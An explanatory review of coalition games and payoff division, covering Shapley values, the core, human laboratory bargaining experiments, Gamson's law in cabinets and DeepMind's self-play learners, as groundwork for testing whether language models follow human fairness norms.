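# How language models form coalitions and split payoffs, and whether they follow human fairness norms

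## Coalition games and the ways a payoff can be split

A coalition game is a game in which groups of players can earn a joint payoff and must agree how to share it. Political parties play one when they form a government after an election that none of them won outright, as do companies that bid together for a contract none could fulfil alone. Each player has to decide whom to join and what share to hold out for. Game theorists have analysed these games since the 1940s, and experimenters have studied people playing them in the laboratory since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have had language models play them. These models, which are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from a large body of human writing.

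Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people dividing things evenly and returning favours, and they may have picked up these habits. Two-player games provide some evidence of this. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a partner part of a sum and both get nothing if the partner refuses. If both players are selfish, a proposer with 100 units should offer 1, because the partner will prefer 1 to nothing. People offer about 40 per cent on average. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

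A language model that offers its partner half may be following a human norm, calculating what the partner will accept, or choosing the number by accident. The offer alone isn't enough to tell which. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the model has $100 to divide and must answer with only an integer, so an answer of 50 fits all three explanations. The ultimatum game also gives the proposer no choice of partner, and half is the only division that stands out. Coalition games between unequal players are more useful because different motives lead to different divisions.

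### Measuring a player's power

Formally, a coalition game consists of a set of players and a characteristic function, which gives the amount that every possible group of players can earn on its own. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Lloyd Shapley (1967) wrote this as v(S), the amount that a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He acknowledged that this description assumes players measure their payoffs on one scale and can transfer them freely to each other, as they can with money. Experiments that pay in points or dollars roughly meet this condition.

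A weighted voting game is a coalition game in which a group wins a prize if its members' combined weights reach a fixed quota. For example, four players might have weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a quota of 3 and a prize of 100 units. The player with weight 2 wins with any one of the others, and the three players with weight 1 win together. The value v(S) of a group S is therefore 100 if S contains one of these combinations, and 0 otherwise.

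A player is pivotal if its departure turns a winning group into a losing one. When the large player teams up with one small player, both are pivotal. If a second small player joins, only the large player is pivotal, because the group would still win if either small player left. In the group of all four, nobody is pivotal.

The Shapley value turns this into a number. It is a player's average added value over all orders in which the players could join:

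$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of players, π runs over all n! joining orders, and S_π(i) is the set of players who join before player i in π. In a voting game, the bracket equals the whole prize when player i brings the group up to the quota and zero otherwise, so the formula counts how often each player is pivotal when they join.

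Four players can arrive in 24 orders. If the large player arrives first, the total is 2, which is not enough to win. If it arrives second or third, it raises the total from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4, and the coalition wins. If it arrives last, the small players have already won with 3. The large player is therefore pivotal in two of the four positions, or 12 of the 24 orders. Each of the three small players is pivotal in four of the other 12, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

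So a player with 40 per cent of the votes has half of the power. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced this use of the value in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The value is also arguably fair, because it is the only way to divide the whole prize that treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives each player the same total whether several games are divided separately or as one combined game.

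A division can be fair in that sense and still be unstable. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away, and in the 2-1-1-1 game it is empty. Suppose a division were in the core. The large player and small player A can win 100 together, so they must already have 100 between them, which leaves nothing for B and C. The same argument with the large player and B leaves nothing for A. All three small players then have nothing, but they could break away and win 100 together, so the division is not in the core after all.

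In actual bargaining, an empty core leads to endless counter-offers. If the large player and A agree on 75 and 25, B can offer to replace A for 20, and A can then offer to accept 15. Once the bids are low enough, the three small players do better to leave out the large one and take 33 each. The large player can then offer one of them 40 to switch sides.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) gives the general rule for games in which a group either wins the prize or gets nothing. The core is empty unless there is a veto player, meaning one whom every winning group needs, and every division in the core gives the whole prize to the veto players. If the quota in the example rises from 3 to 4, the large player becomes a veto player, because the small players together reach only 3. The only division in the core then gives the large player all 100 units. The large player's Shapley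 value is still 1/2, though, because it is now pivotal when it arrives third or fourth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that the two methods can give such different answers because the Shapley value measures what a player contributes on average, while the core reflects what the player could insist on.

The empty core is convenient for experimenters. A better offer can upset any division of the 100 units, so stability cannot explain why players settle on one split over another. The explanation must come from the bargaining rules and the players' habits.

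### Rival predictions for one pair

Suppose the large player and one small player have formed a coalition. How do they share the 100 units?

An equal split gives every member the same share whatever its weight or bargaining power, so 50/50. A proportional split matches each share to the weight that the member contributes. Here that is two to one, or 67/33. The sociologist William Gamson built a theory of coalitions on this rule in 1961, and Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber note that it often goes by the name of Gamson's law. If shares follow the Shapley values instead, the ratio is 1/2 to 1/6, or three to one, which gives 75/25. (This needs an extra step. The Shapley value divides the prize among all four players, and someone has to rescale it to the two who are in the coalition.)

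Selfish play under a final offer gives the most lopsided split. If the large player proposes a division that its partner can only accept or reject, and both have a fallback payoff (what a player receives if there is no agreement) of zero, the large player offers 1 and keeps 99, in whole units. The small player would keep 99 if it made the final offer instead, so the split doesn't depend on the players' weights.

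These four numbers are far enough apart that a decent experiment should be able to distinguish them, but two complications affect the middle of the range.

One is that selfish players reach different splits under different bargaining rules. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, work through a five-player relative of the example, with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, under two sets of rules. In the offer version a randomly chosen player proposes a complete division and the others vote on it. If it fails, chance picks a new proposer. A large player who gets to propose should keep 6/7 of the prize, because a small partner will settle for the 1/7 that it could expect if the vote failed. In the demand version players take turns to name only their own share, until the demands of some winning group fit within the prize. There the large player should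 get 3/4 and its partner 1/4, which is exactly their ratio of votes. The same reasoning in the 2-1-1-1 game gives the large proposer 80/20 under the offer rules and 67/33 under the demand rules. So a 67/33 split, which looks like a norm of proportionality, is also what selfish players should arrive at when they bargain by demands. (People turned out to be less sensitive to the change of rules than this theory predicts.)

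The other complication is that people can mix motives. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2019) asked impartial observers to divide money among other people and found that a blend of the equal split and the Shapley value described their choices well. A blend of one part equal split (50/50) and two parts Shapley value (75/25) gives 67/33 again, so an average of 67 for the large player is weak evidence for proportional thinking. That average could even come from a group in which a third of the players split equally and the rest follow the Shapley value, with nobody choosing 67. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs the individual divisions, and preferably more than one set of weights.

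Some games cannot show whether players want an equal split or a split by bargaining power, however good the data are. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) describes a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and 50 are enough to govern. No party can govern alone but any two can govern together, so each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a 49-seat party joins the 2-seat party, both ways of splitting the payoff give each party half.

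| Rule | Weights 2-1-1-1, quota 3: large player / one small player | Seats 49-49-2, quota 50: a 49-seat party / the 2-seat party |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Proportional split | 67 / 33 | 96 / 4 |
| In proportion to Shapley values | 75 / 25 | 50 / 50 |
| Selfish final offer by the first player named | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 |

A language model that offers the 2-seat party half of the ministries might be following a norm of equality, or it might equally have worked out that the small party has as many possible partners as anyone else. Equal splits in this game, or in any game where every player is equally powerful, therefore can't show whether the model is following a fairness norm. The game can still identify players who simply divide ministries in proportion to seats, since they would offer the small party about 4 per cent.

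### Base models, post-training and self-play

How the players were trained also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes finetuning on example answers, then preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

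Nearly all the models the public uses have gone through post-training. Olmo's developers also release versions saved after each stage of training, so a researcher can give the same game to the base model and its successors and see where a behaviour appears. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes such comparisons, though not about bargaining. One Olmo 3 version is especially useful because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first finetuning it on example answers.

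In self-play, agents start out knowing nothing, play one another many times, and learn only from the rewards, without seeing any human examples. Bachrach and his co-authors trained agents this way on weighted voting games, and the agents' average rewards were close to the Shapley values. Such agents are a useful baseline for judging language models. If they split equally in some game, then the game's incentives are enough to produce equal splits there, and we don't need a human norm to explain why a language model does the same. In the 49-49-2 parliament, an agent that had learned only the value of its own vote could well end up at a 50/50 split.

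### Where an equal split could come from

If a language model playing the large player in the 2-1-1-1 game offers a small partner 50, there are at least three possible explanations.

The model may have learned the norm from human text. This would be a human-text prior, a tendency that a model picks up from human writing before any training on the task. If this explanation is right, base models should already show the tendency. They should also show the rest of the human pattern, including less attractive parts such as turning down a profitable but insulting offer.

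Alternatively, the model may have learned to favor equal splits in post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out that human evaluators tend to approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. Training on that approval could teach a model to do what people endorse, though people often act differently when their own money is at stake, for example by bluffing or retaliating. If post-training is the source, equal splits should be rarer in base models and become more common through the stages of post-training. They should also vary by developer, as ultimatum offers do in Affonso's study. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers also use different training text, but it fits the broader finding of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026).

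These two explanations are hard to separate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns from text to imitate a wide range of characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, both explanations partly account for a fair-minded Assistant, because the model learned both fairness and greed from human writing and post-training favored fairness. A more practical question is how much of the equal splitting is present before post-training and how much comes later.

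Finally, a model asked for an integer may answer 50 only because it is a round number and half of 100, not for any social reason. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a version of the game that can test this. The partner cannot refuse and receives four times whatever the model gives up from its $100, so equal payoffs require a gift of $20, which leaves both sides with $80. A model that still gives $50 keeps $50 while its partner receives $200, which might be generous but is not an equal split.

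The rules of the game can also make an equal split the selfish choice. An experimenter could pair the large player with one small player, exclude the other two, and let the pair alternate offers, with each refusal multiplying the prize by a factor δ below 1. Garrido-Merchán goes through the standard solution, where σ is the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets σ of the smaller prize, which is worth δσ today. The proposer must therefore offer δσ and keeps σ = 1 − δσ, so σ = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer keeps 53 per cent when δ is 0.9 and barely more than 50 per cent when δ is 0.99, so two patient and entirely selfish players split the prize almost evenly. The large player's extra weight no longer matters, because all of its power came from being able to turn to someone else.

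A player may also fail to see its own power. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with an example in which three legislators divide a prize of 100 by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if her plan fails, then Carol if his does. If all three plans fail, Alice gets 10, Bob 20 and Carol 60. Alice can keep the entire prize, even though Carol looks strongest, and working backward from the last round shows why. In that round, Carol needs one more vote and can win Alice's by offering her 10, which leaves Bob with nothing. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he offers Alice the same 10 and leaves Carol with nothing. Carol would therefore get nothing if Alice's plan failed, so Alice can win her vote in the first round without offering her anything.

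Few people would work out this argument while bargaining. A proposer who cannot follow it, or who doubts that Carol can, has a good reason to offer something near half. Agranov and her co-authors show formally that, even without any taste for fairness, a proposer's best offer approaches an equal split within the smallest winning coalition as she becomes less sure how others judge their prospects. This holds if she also gives little thought to later rounds or expects little from them. In their laboratory, too, equal splits became much more common when the game went from one round to three.

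The 2-1-1-1 game has only 24 joining orders, few enough for anyone to list. The calculation becomes much harder with many players. Kakimura and Terai (2025) note in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* that computing the Shapley values of a voting game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even in the small game, though, a language model could see that one player has 2 of the 5 votes but miss that this player can win with any one of the other three.

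An experimenter can check before play begins whether a model can read the payoffs. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba identified its own best payoff in 11 of 12 tests and voted correctly on all 12 ballots in which its vote was pivotal. These results make it unlikely that the model simply misread the payoffs, but they don't show that it understood its bargaining power, which depends on what the other players could do without it.

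## How people form coalitions and divide payoffs in experiments

People in coalition experiments regularly leave somebody out, and whether the remaining members share equally depends a great deal on the rules and on how easily they can see who is strong. The usual claim that people share equally is wrong often enough to be a misleading standard for judging whether a language model splits payoffs the way people do.

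### Free bargaining among three players

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) had students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three with almost no fixed procedure. The students played as A, B and C and had five minutes to agree on a coalition and how to divide its payoff. Any player could propose any coalition they would belong to, at any time, and all three saw every offer. A coalition formed as soon as everyone in it agreed. Players had to wait 15 seconds before accepting an offer, which gave the third player a chance to make a better one. The experiment ran for 12 sessions, each with 30 students and ten games, and produced 1,200 group outcomes.

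All three players together (the grand coalition) could always earn 120 units, and a player alone earned nothing. The games differed in what the pairs could earn. A and B were the most valuable pair in every game and B and C the least valuable, so A was the strongest player and C the weakest. In five of the games, the pairs could earn so much that the core was empty.

Only 82 of 600 groups (14 per cent) formed the grand coalition when the core was empty, compared with 285 of 600 (48 per cent) when it was not. Shinoda and Funaki conclude that the existence of a core strongly encourages people to include everyone. But their results for the individual games fit a simpler explanation at least as well:

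| What A and B could earn without C | Core | Grand coalitions, out of 120 groups per game |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (four games) | Empty | 11 to 19 |
| 100 (one game) | Empty | 26 |
| 100 (two games) | Not empty | 31 in each |
| 90 (two games) | Not empty | 51 and 63 |
| 70 (one game) | Not empty | 109 |

The less A and B could earn on their own, the more often they included C. When they could earn 100, whether the game had a core made little difference, though in one of those games the core was a single division (70/30/20) that players could easily miss. In the four games of the top row, A and B could earn the full 120 by themselves, so they had nothing to gain by including C. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge this problem and suggest games that would avoid it.

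In the games with a core, 65 per cent of the grand coalitions chose a division in it. The figure is this high largely because of the game in the last row, where the core was large enough to include the equal split of 40 each, and all 109 grand coalitions chose a division in the core. In the other four games, 76 of 176 grand coalitions did so, or 43 per cent.

Many of the other divisions were in the equal division core, a larger set that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1972. A division is in the equal division core if no group could make all its members better off by breaking away and sharing its earnings equally. Suppose A and B can earn 90, A and C 70, and B and C 50, and the three players agree on 45/40/35. A and B get 85 between them, so they could both do better by breaking away and taking, say, 47 and 43. The division is therefore not in the core. But if A and B split their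 90 equally, A would still get 45. No one in the other pairs would gain from an equal split either, so the division is in the equal division core.

Across all ten games, 71 per cent of the 367 grand coalitions chose a division in this set, and 40 per cent split the money equally. The two groups overlap because the equal split was in the core in one game. Only 26 grand coalitions did neither. People therefore seem to have looked for breakaway groups, but mostly ones that would split equally.

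The most common outcome was a coalition of just A and B, which 520 groups formed. A and B often split the payoff equally, even though A was stronger in theory. C could avoid exclusion by offering A more than half of what A and B could earn together. A received more than this amount in 242 of the 265 coalitions between A and C. C sometimes gave up so much that B and C would both have earned more by forming a coalition and splitting equally, but they rarely did.

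Equal three-way splits were most common in the early rounds, and divisions became more uneven as players gained experience. A chat window made the grand coalition more likely. It also lowered A's average payoff by about 4 units and raised B's and C's by 3 to 4 each, mainly because fewer players were left with nothing. The students sent very few messages, so it is unclear what they said that caused these changes.

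People also exclude others when all players are equally strong. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, used a game in which three identical players could earn 300 units together and any two could earn 260. Over 86 per cent of the coalitions were pairs. In one version, the excluded player got nothing. Three-way coalitions were more common than pairs in the first round of that version, but pairs were more common by the second. In another version, the excluded player received 100 units, and the share of pairs rose from 78 to 95 per cent, perhaps because people felt less guilty about leaving someone out.

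Equal splits were the most common division in these pairs and became more common with experience. But the two partners were equally powerful, as in the 49-49-2 parliament, so an equal split is weak evidence of their motives. Their exclusion of the third player is stronger evidence, because most people preferred 130 each for themselves and one partner to an equal three-way split that would have given everyone 100.

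### Equal shares when power is hard to see

Agranov and colleagues tested whether people share more equally when they find it harder to work out who is in a strong bargaining position. Three players divided a prize by majority vote. In the three-round version, everyone got nothing if all three proposals failed, and players learned one round ahead who would propose next. A selfish first proposer can keep the whole prize if everyone reasons perfectly, like Alice in the example of the three legislators.

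The shorter versions require less of this reasoning. In the two-round version, the two proposers each had a fallback payoff of 5 per cent of the prize and the third player had 90 per cent, which is roughly what selfish players would expect on reaching the last round of the longer game. The one-round version had the same fallback payoffs, but players didn't need to look ahead. In every version, a selfish first proposer should keep 95 to 100 per cent of the prize, but each extra round makes this solution harder to find.

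The experimenters ran all three versions at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) and at Caltech, where students average higher on the math section of the SAT, the US college admissions test (795, against 675 at UCI). Participants played each version 15 or 20 times in changing groups, and the results below come from roughly the second half of the matches.

| Rounds | Equal offers: Caltech | Equal offers: UCI | Proposer's share of accepted offers: Caltech | Proposer's share of accepted offers: UCI |
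|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 14% | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 25% | 51% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 83% | 50% | 43% |

An offer counts as equal if the shares within the proposed coalition differ by no more than 5 per cent of the prize, even if the third player gets nothing. The three-round figures for equal offers cover matches in which a different player would make the second proposal. Equal offers were rarer when the first proposer would also make the second proposal (32 per cent at Caltech and 71 per cent at UCI).

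Participants were quite willing to exploit each other when they could see how. In the one-round game at Caltech, 86 per cent of proposals gave a share to only one partner, always the player with the low fallback payoff. If participants had a fixed preference for equal shares, it would have appeared in this game too.

The two-round game is trickier. The player with the 90 per cent fallback payoff looks strong but, like Carol, is weak, because the next proposer will leave her out. When Caltech students made an offer to a single partner, they picked the wrong one 12 per cent of the time. At UCI, almost two-thirds of such offers went to the wrong partner.

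Voters also behaved differently in the longer game. In the one-round game, inequality had no detectable effect on their votes once the analysis controlled for their own share. In the three-round game, voters at both universities were more likely to reject unequal offers, which gave even a selfish proposer a reason to be fair. Agranov and her co-authors calculated which offer would have earned the proposer the most, given how people voted. At Caltech, the proposer's share in that offer was 76 per cent in the one-round game and 53 per cent in the three-round game. At UCI, it was 73 and 51 per cent.

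The three-round game also looks more symmetric, because everyone starts with a fallback payoff of zero, and that alone could encourage equal splits. But the two-round game keeps the unequal fallback payoffs, and equal offers still rose from 14 to 51 per cent at UCI. At Caltech, where most students could still find the weak partner, they rose only from 15 to 25 per cent. Analytic skill therefore seems to delay the move to equality without preventing it, although students at the two universities probably differ in other ways too.

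People may split payoffs equally because a game is complicated, so a language model that does the same may be matching their behavior without sharing a fairness norm. A better test is to make the model's bargaining power obvious and see whether it then takes more, as people do.

### Seats or bargaining power

Most bargaining theories predict that a party's share depends on its pivotality, meaning how many different majorities it can complete. A small party can then demand a lot if several larger ones need it. But researchers have long found that parties in real coalition governments receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, a pattern known as Gamson's law. Laboratory bargaining is closer to the theories. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (Kamm and Siegenthaler, 2022) reviews earlier experiments and finds that pivotality is the main influence on shares, with a slight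 pull towards proportionality.

One proposed explanation for the difference between politicians and participants in experiments is the order of decisions. Politicians often choose their partners first and divide the ministries afterwards, when they can no longer credibly threaten to leave. In most experiments, participants choose partners and divide the payoff at the same time.

In one experiment, 432 students at the University of Valencia divided 100 points in groups of three or four parties. Each vote belonged to a real participant. One member bargained for each party, and all its members shared the winnings equally, so splitting the points in proportion to votes gave every person in the coalition the same amount. This gave large parties a good argument for a large share, which they lack when a single player holds several votes.

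The four parties had 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and needed 4 to win. The winning coalitions are the same as in the 2-1-1-1 game, so the party with 2 votes is no more powerful than those with 1. The theory that Kamm and Siegenthaler use gives each party a fixed price, such that the prices in every smallest winning coalition add up to the whole prize. The three smaller parties can win together, so each costs one third, which leaves two thirds for the largest party when it joins one of them. Pivotality thus predicts 67/33 between the largest party and a one-vote party, while proportionality predicts 75/25. (In the 2-1-1-1 game, 67/33 was the proportional split.)

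In the baseline version, parties could agree only on a complete division. The best-fitting mixture for the proposers' shares put a weight of 0.54 on the pivotality prediction and 0.38 on the proportional one. When parties could commit to partners before agreeing on a division, the weights were 0.19 on pivotality and 0.69 on proportionality. In a third version, parties could commit to partners only once they could also agree on divisions, and the results were close to the baseline. The shift toward proportional shares therefore depended on when parties could commit, not just on whether they could.

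Early commitment cut the median distance from proportional shares from 9.0 to 2.3 percentage points. This effect of timing is much clearer than the effect of pivotality without early commitment. Baseline divisions were about equally far from both predictions, and the two baseline weights are not significantly different from each other, so the paper's summary that pivotality dictates outcomes without early commitment is too strong.

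Small parties gave up bargaining power by agreeing to commit early, but they had reason to. In the four-party game, a one-vote party could expect only about 17 points on average from open bargaining, because it was often left out, while early commitment offered it a safe 25. Participants seem to have learned this as they played. Of the groups that could commit early or late, a third committed early in the first round, and all of them did from the seventh round on.

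Voters may be another reason cabinets are proportional. Martin and Vanberg argue in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* that most voters judge a coalition deal by whether their party's share of ministries matches its size. Parties therefore divide the ministries proportionally and compensate the stronger bargainer in ways voters notice less, such as concessions on technical policies. If so, a count of ministries shows only part of what each party received.

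Real cabinets are also less proportional than researchers had thought. *Refining Gamson* (Martin and Vanberg, 2026) re-analysed data on 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 democracies. Earlier studies mostly fitted a straight line to each party's share of seats and ministries, and found that each additional percentage point of seats brought about 0.8 points of ministries. This method does not account for the shares in a government having to add up to one, so that one party's gain is another's loss. The new analysis uses the logarithms of ratios between parties. On average, a 4 per cent increase in a party's relative seat share goes with an increase of only about 3 per cent in its share of ministries, rather than the 5-to-4 relationship in the older work.

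For two parties with seats in a ratio of two to one, the new estimate implies a split of about 62/38 instead of 67/33. In the 49-49-2 parliament, a 2-seat party that joined a 49-seat one would get about 9 per cent of the ministries. That is more than twice its proportional share, but nowhere near the half that its bargaining power would justify. (Few real cabinets are that lopsided, so this is an extrapolation.)

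The relationship between seats and ministries also varies widely across governments. In 148 of the 308 governments it was significantly weaker than the older estimate, and in 17 it was significantly stronger. The new statistical model includes no measure of bargaining power, so these results don't show that pivotality explains the difference. A language model that divides ministries exactly by seats would be following Gamson's law more closely than politicians do.

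### Human patterns to test a model against

The rules of bargaining can greatly affect which coalitions people form and how they divide the payoff. In a 2012 experiment, John Nash and colleagues used the same ten games as Shinoda and Funaki, but their players stayed in the same groups throughout and voted for one member to divide the money. Nearly all of the groups formed the grand coalition, and more than half of those split the money equally.

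*An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of apparent generosity that depends on the bargaining rules. In one four-player game, one player added nothing to any coalition. When people could make and revise offers freely, without chat, 27 of 44 groups formed a coalition of the other three players, and only 3 included everyone. Under a stricter procedure, any player could reject a proposal, and a proposer whose offer failed had to leave with only what they could earn alone. With these rules, 18 of 40 groups included everyone, and 7 left out only the player who added nothing. Proposers probably included that player to avoid a rejection rather than out of kindness.

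A comparison between people and a language model therefore has to use the same rules for both, and "people split equally" is too simple a standard. These more specific patterns would make a better test, with the caution that they come mostly from university students:

- People usually leave a player out when a smaller group can earn nearly as much without them, and they do so more often with experience.
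- They offer equal shares more often when bargaining power is hard to work out, and exploit a weak partner when the weakness is obvious.
- A weak player who risks exclusion offers a strong one more than half.
- Open bargaining produces shares between the proportional split and the split by pivotality. If people can commit to partners first, the shares move close to proportional.
- Free chat makes people more likely to include everyone, and can make equal divisions more common.

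## Self-play learners in weighted voting games

The standard example of self-play in weighted voting games is the 2020 work of Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their neural networks are tiny by today's standards but still useful for comparison with language models, because they learned without human examples.

### Offers and demands

The agents played under two sets of rules. The simpler game, Propose-Accept, works as follows:

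1. Everyone sees all the weights and the quota. Chance picks one agent as the proposer.
2. The proposer divides the prize in whole units. Every agent with a share above zero is in the team, and the team's combined weight must reach the quota.
3. The other team members each accept or decline. Agents outside the team have no vote.
4. If all of them accept, the team collects the prize and the game ends.
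5. If anyone declines, the game continues with a fixed probability and chance picks a new proposer. Otherwise the game breaks down and nobody gets anything.

An agent that declines therefore takes two risks. The game may end, or the next proposer may leave it out.

In the second game, Team Patches, agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with several coloured patches, and each demands a number of units only for itself. The game ends as soon as the agents standing on one patch have enough combined weight to meet the quota and their demands add up to no more than the prize. For example, if the quota is 15 and the prize is 7 units, agents with weights 7 and 8 can win together by demanding 3 and 4. If both demand 4, there is no deal. Any units the team doesn't demand are lost, and everyone gets nothing if there is no agreement after 100 steps.

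Each game had five agents and a quota of 15. The experimenters drew the weights from a bell curve around 6 and left out boards (sets of weights) on which all five agents had the same power. In the main comparison, the agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 boards and then played on 50 boards they had not seen, so they could not rely on memorised splits.

When weights are near 6, any three agents can usually win and no two can, so the agents have nearly equal power. Power becomes unequal when some agents are unusually heavy or light. On a board with weights 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5, for instance, the two heaviest agents can also win as a pair. They have Shapley values of 1/4 each, and the other three have 1/6 each, even though one has weight 5 and the other two have weight 6.

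### Learners against simple bots

Bachrach and his co-authors compared the learners with two hand-written bots in Propose-Accept. One bot offered shares in proportion to the team members' weights, and the other offered shares in proportion to their Shapley values. In groups of five learners, each learner earned 0.203 of the prize on average. When a bot took one learner's place, the weight-proportional bot earned 0.178 and the Shapley-proportional bot 0.185. (The learners' figure must be slightly too high, because five agents who share one prize cannot average more than 0.2.)

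These results are weak evidence that proportional sharing is a bad strategy, because the bots were poor negotiators in other ways. They chose at random among all the winning teams they could belong to, including teams with members they didn't need. They also accepted an exactly proportional offer only half the time, and an offer that gave them an extra 10 per cent of the prize only 62 per cent of the time.

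The learners may also have discovered the bots' weaknesses during training, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they trained with bots. It first describes the learners as training only with one another, then describes four learners training alongside a bot for the comparison. In a further test, the learners trained with the weight-proportional bot and then faced the Shapley-proportional one, which earned 0.188 instead of 0.185. Training with a particular bot therefore made little difference, although the two bots shared most of their weaknesses.

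### Flatter shares on unequal boards

The experimenters separately compared each agent's average reward over many games and training runs with its Shapley value, using 20 boards. Most averages were close to the Shapley values in both Propose-Accept and Team Patches.

The match was even closer on boards with less variation in weights, but a close match is also easier to get on those boards. When all agents have equal power, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and almost any strategy that treats them alike will produce that average.

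On unequal boards, powerful agents still earned more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts. Bachrach and his co-authors considered whether the networks were simply unable to work out who was powerful. They trained an even smaller network to predict Shapley values from the weights and quota, and it did so accurately on new boards. They then gave the bargaining agents everyone's Shapley values as input, and the gap was just as small as before.

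They attribute the difference to how the agents learn. Each agent tries to increase its own reward under a particular set of rules while its partners keep changing their behaviour. An agent may fail to find the best strategy, or the whole group may settle on a pattern that differs from the Shapley value. A preference for equality cannot be the cause, since each agent's reward depended only on its own share.

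The tests rule out ignorance of the Shapley values as the main cause. But the explanation doesn't account for why the learners' shares are too equal rather than too unequal. One possible reason is that the proposer is chosen at random. This is easier to see when average rewards are considered separately from individual deals.

### Average rewards and individual deals

Suppose three equal players play a game in which any two can win a prize of 100, and the proposer is chosen at random. If proposers always include everyone and split the prize equally, each player averages 33. Each player also averages 33 if proposers always keep 99 and give 1 to a randomly chosen partner, because each player proposes a third of the time. But every deal in the second case is extremely unequal and leaves one player out.

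The same problem affects games with unequal players. Bachrach and his co-authors analyze a board with a quota of 5 and weights equivalent to 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, where the prize is 20 units and the number of rounds is fixed. They work backward from the last round, as in the three-legislator example. An agent that refuses in that round gets nothing, so it should accept a single unit. The smallest winning team is both heavy agents and one light agent, so a heavy proposer keeps 18 units and gives its two partners 1 each.

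An extra round greatly improves the partners' bargaining position. In the second-to-last round, a heavy agent that refuses an offer gets 4.4 units on average, and a light agent about 3.7. A heavy proposer must therefore offer 5 units to the other heavy agent and 4 to a light one, which leaves it with 11. Selfish agents make more balanced offers in this round only because their partners would get more by refusing than they would in the last round.

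The table compares average shares on this board under different patterns of play. The ten-round figures are from the paper, and the others follow from the rules.

| Pattern of play | Average for each heavy agent | Average for each light agent |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents split equally | 20% | 20% |
| Selfish play, one round only | 22% | 19% |
| Selfish play, with an even chance of breakdown after each refusal | 26% | 16% |
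| Shapley value | 30% | 13% |
| Selfish play, ten rounds | 31% | 12% |
| The cheapest team forms and splits equally | 33% | 11% |

The one-round game has the most lopsided deals, with a heavy proposer taking 90 per cent of the prize. Its average payoffs are still nearly equal, and among the most equal in the table, because every agent has the same chance of becoming the proposer. In the last row, team members always split the prize equally, but heavy agents average three times as much as light ones because the team always includes both heavy agents and only one light agent.

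Averages that are more equal than the Shapley values could therefore come from generous deals or from very greedy ones. When a refusal is likely to end the game, a proposer can exploit its partners more, and the averages move towards equality. If a refusal had a 50 per cent chance of ending the game, a selfish heavy proposer on this board would keep about 79 per cent of the prize. Bachrach and his co-authors do not report the probability that a refusal ended the game or how the learners split the prize within teams, so we cannot tell from their results whether the more equal averages came from this effect, imperfect learning or both.

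*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, and *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's research, describes the learners as sharing gains fairly. That is a reasonable description of rewards over many games, but in any single game an agent outside the winning team gets nothing. To compare a language model with these learners, an experimenter needs to record who joined each team, who proposed and what each member received.

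The bargaining situation also affects agents' shares, even when the characteristic function stays the same. In Team Patches, when the experimenters moved the heaviest agent's starting point further from the patches, its average share fell substantially, although its weight and Shapley value had not changed. The other agents had more time to form a team before it arrived.

### Equal deals without a human norm

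Later work did examine the deals themselves. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, trained agents to represent three delivery companies that can save money by sharing routes. Each company has one depot and three customers, and the companies divide the saving as their payoff. The rules resemble Propose-Accept, but a refusal reduces the eventual payoff by 5 per cent instead of risking an immediate breakdown.

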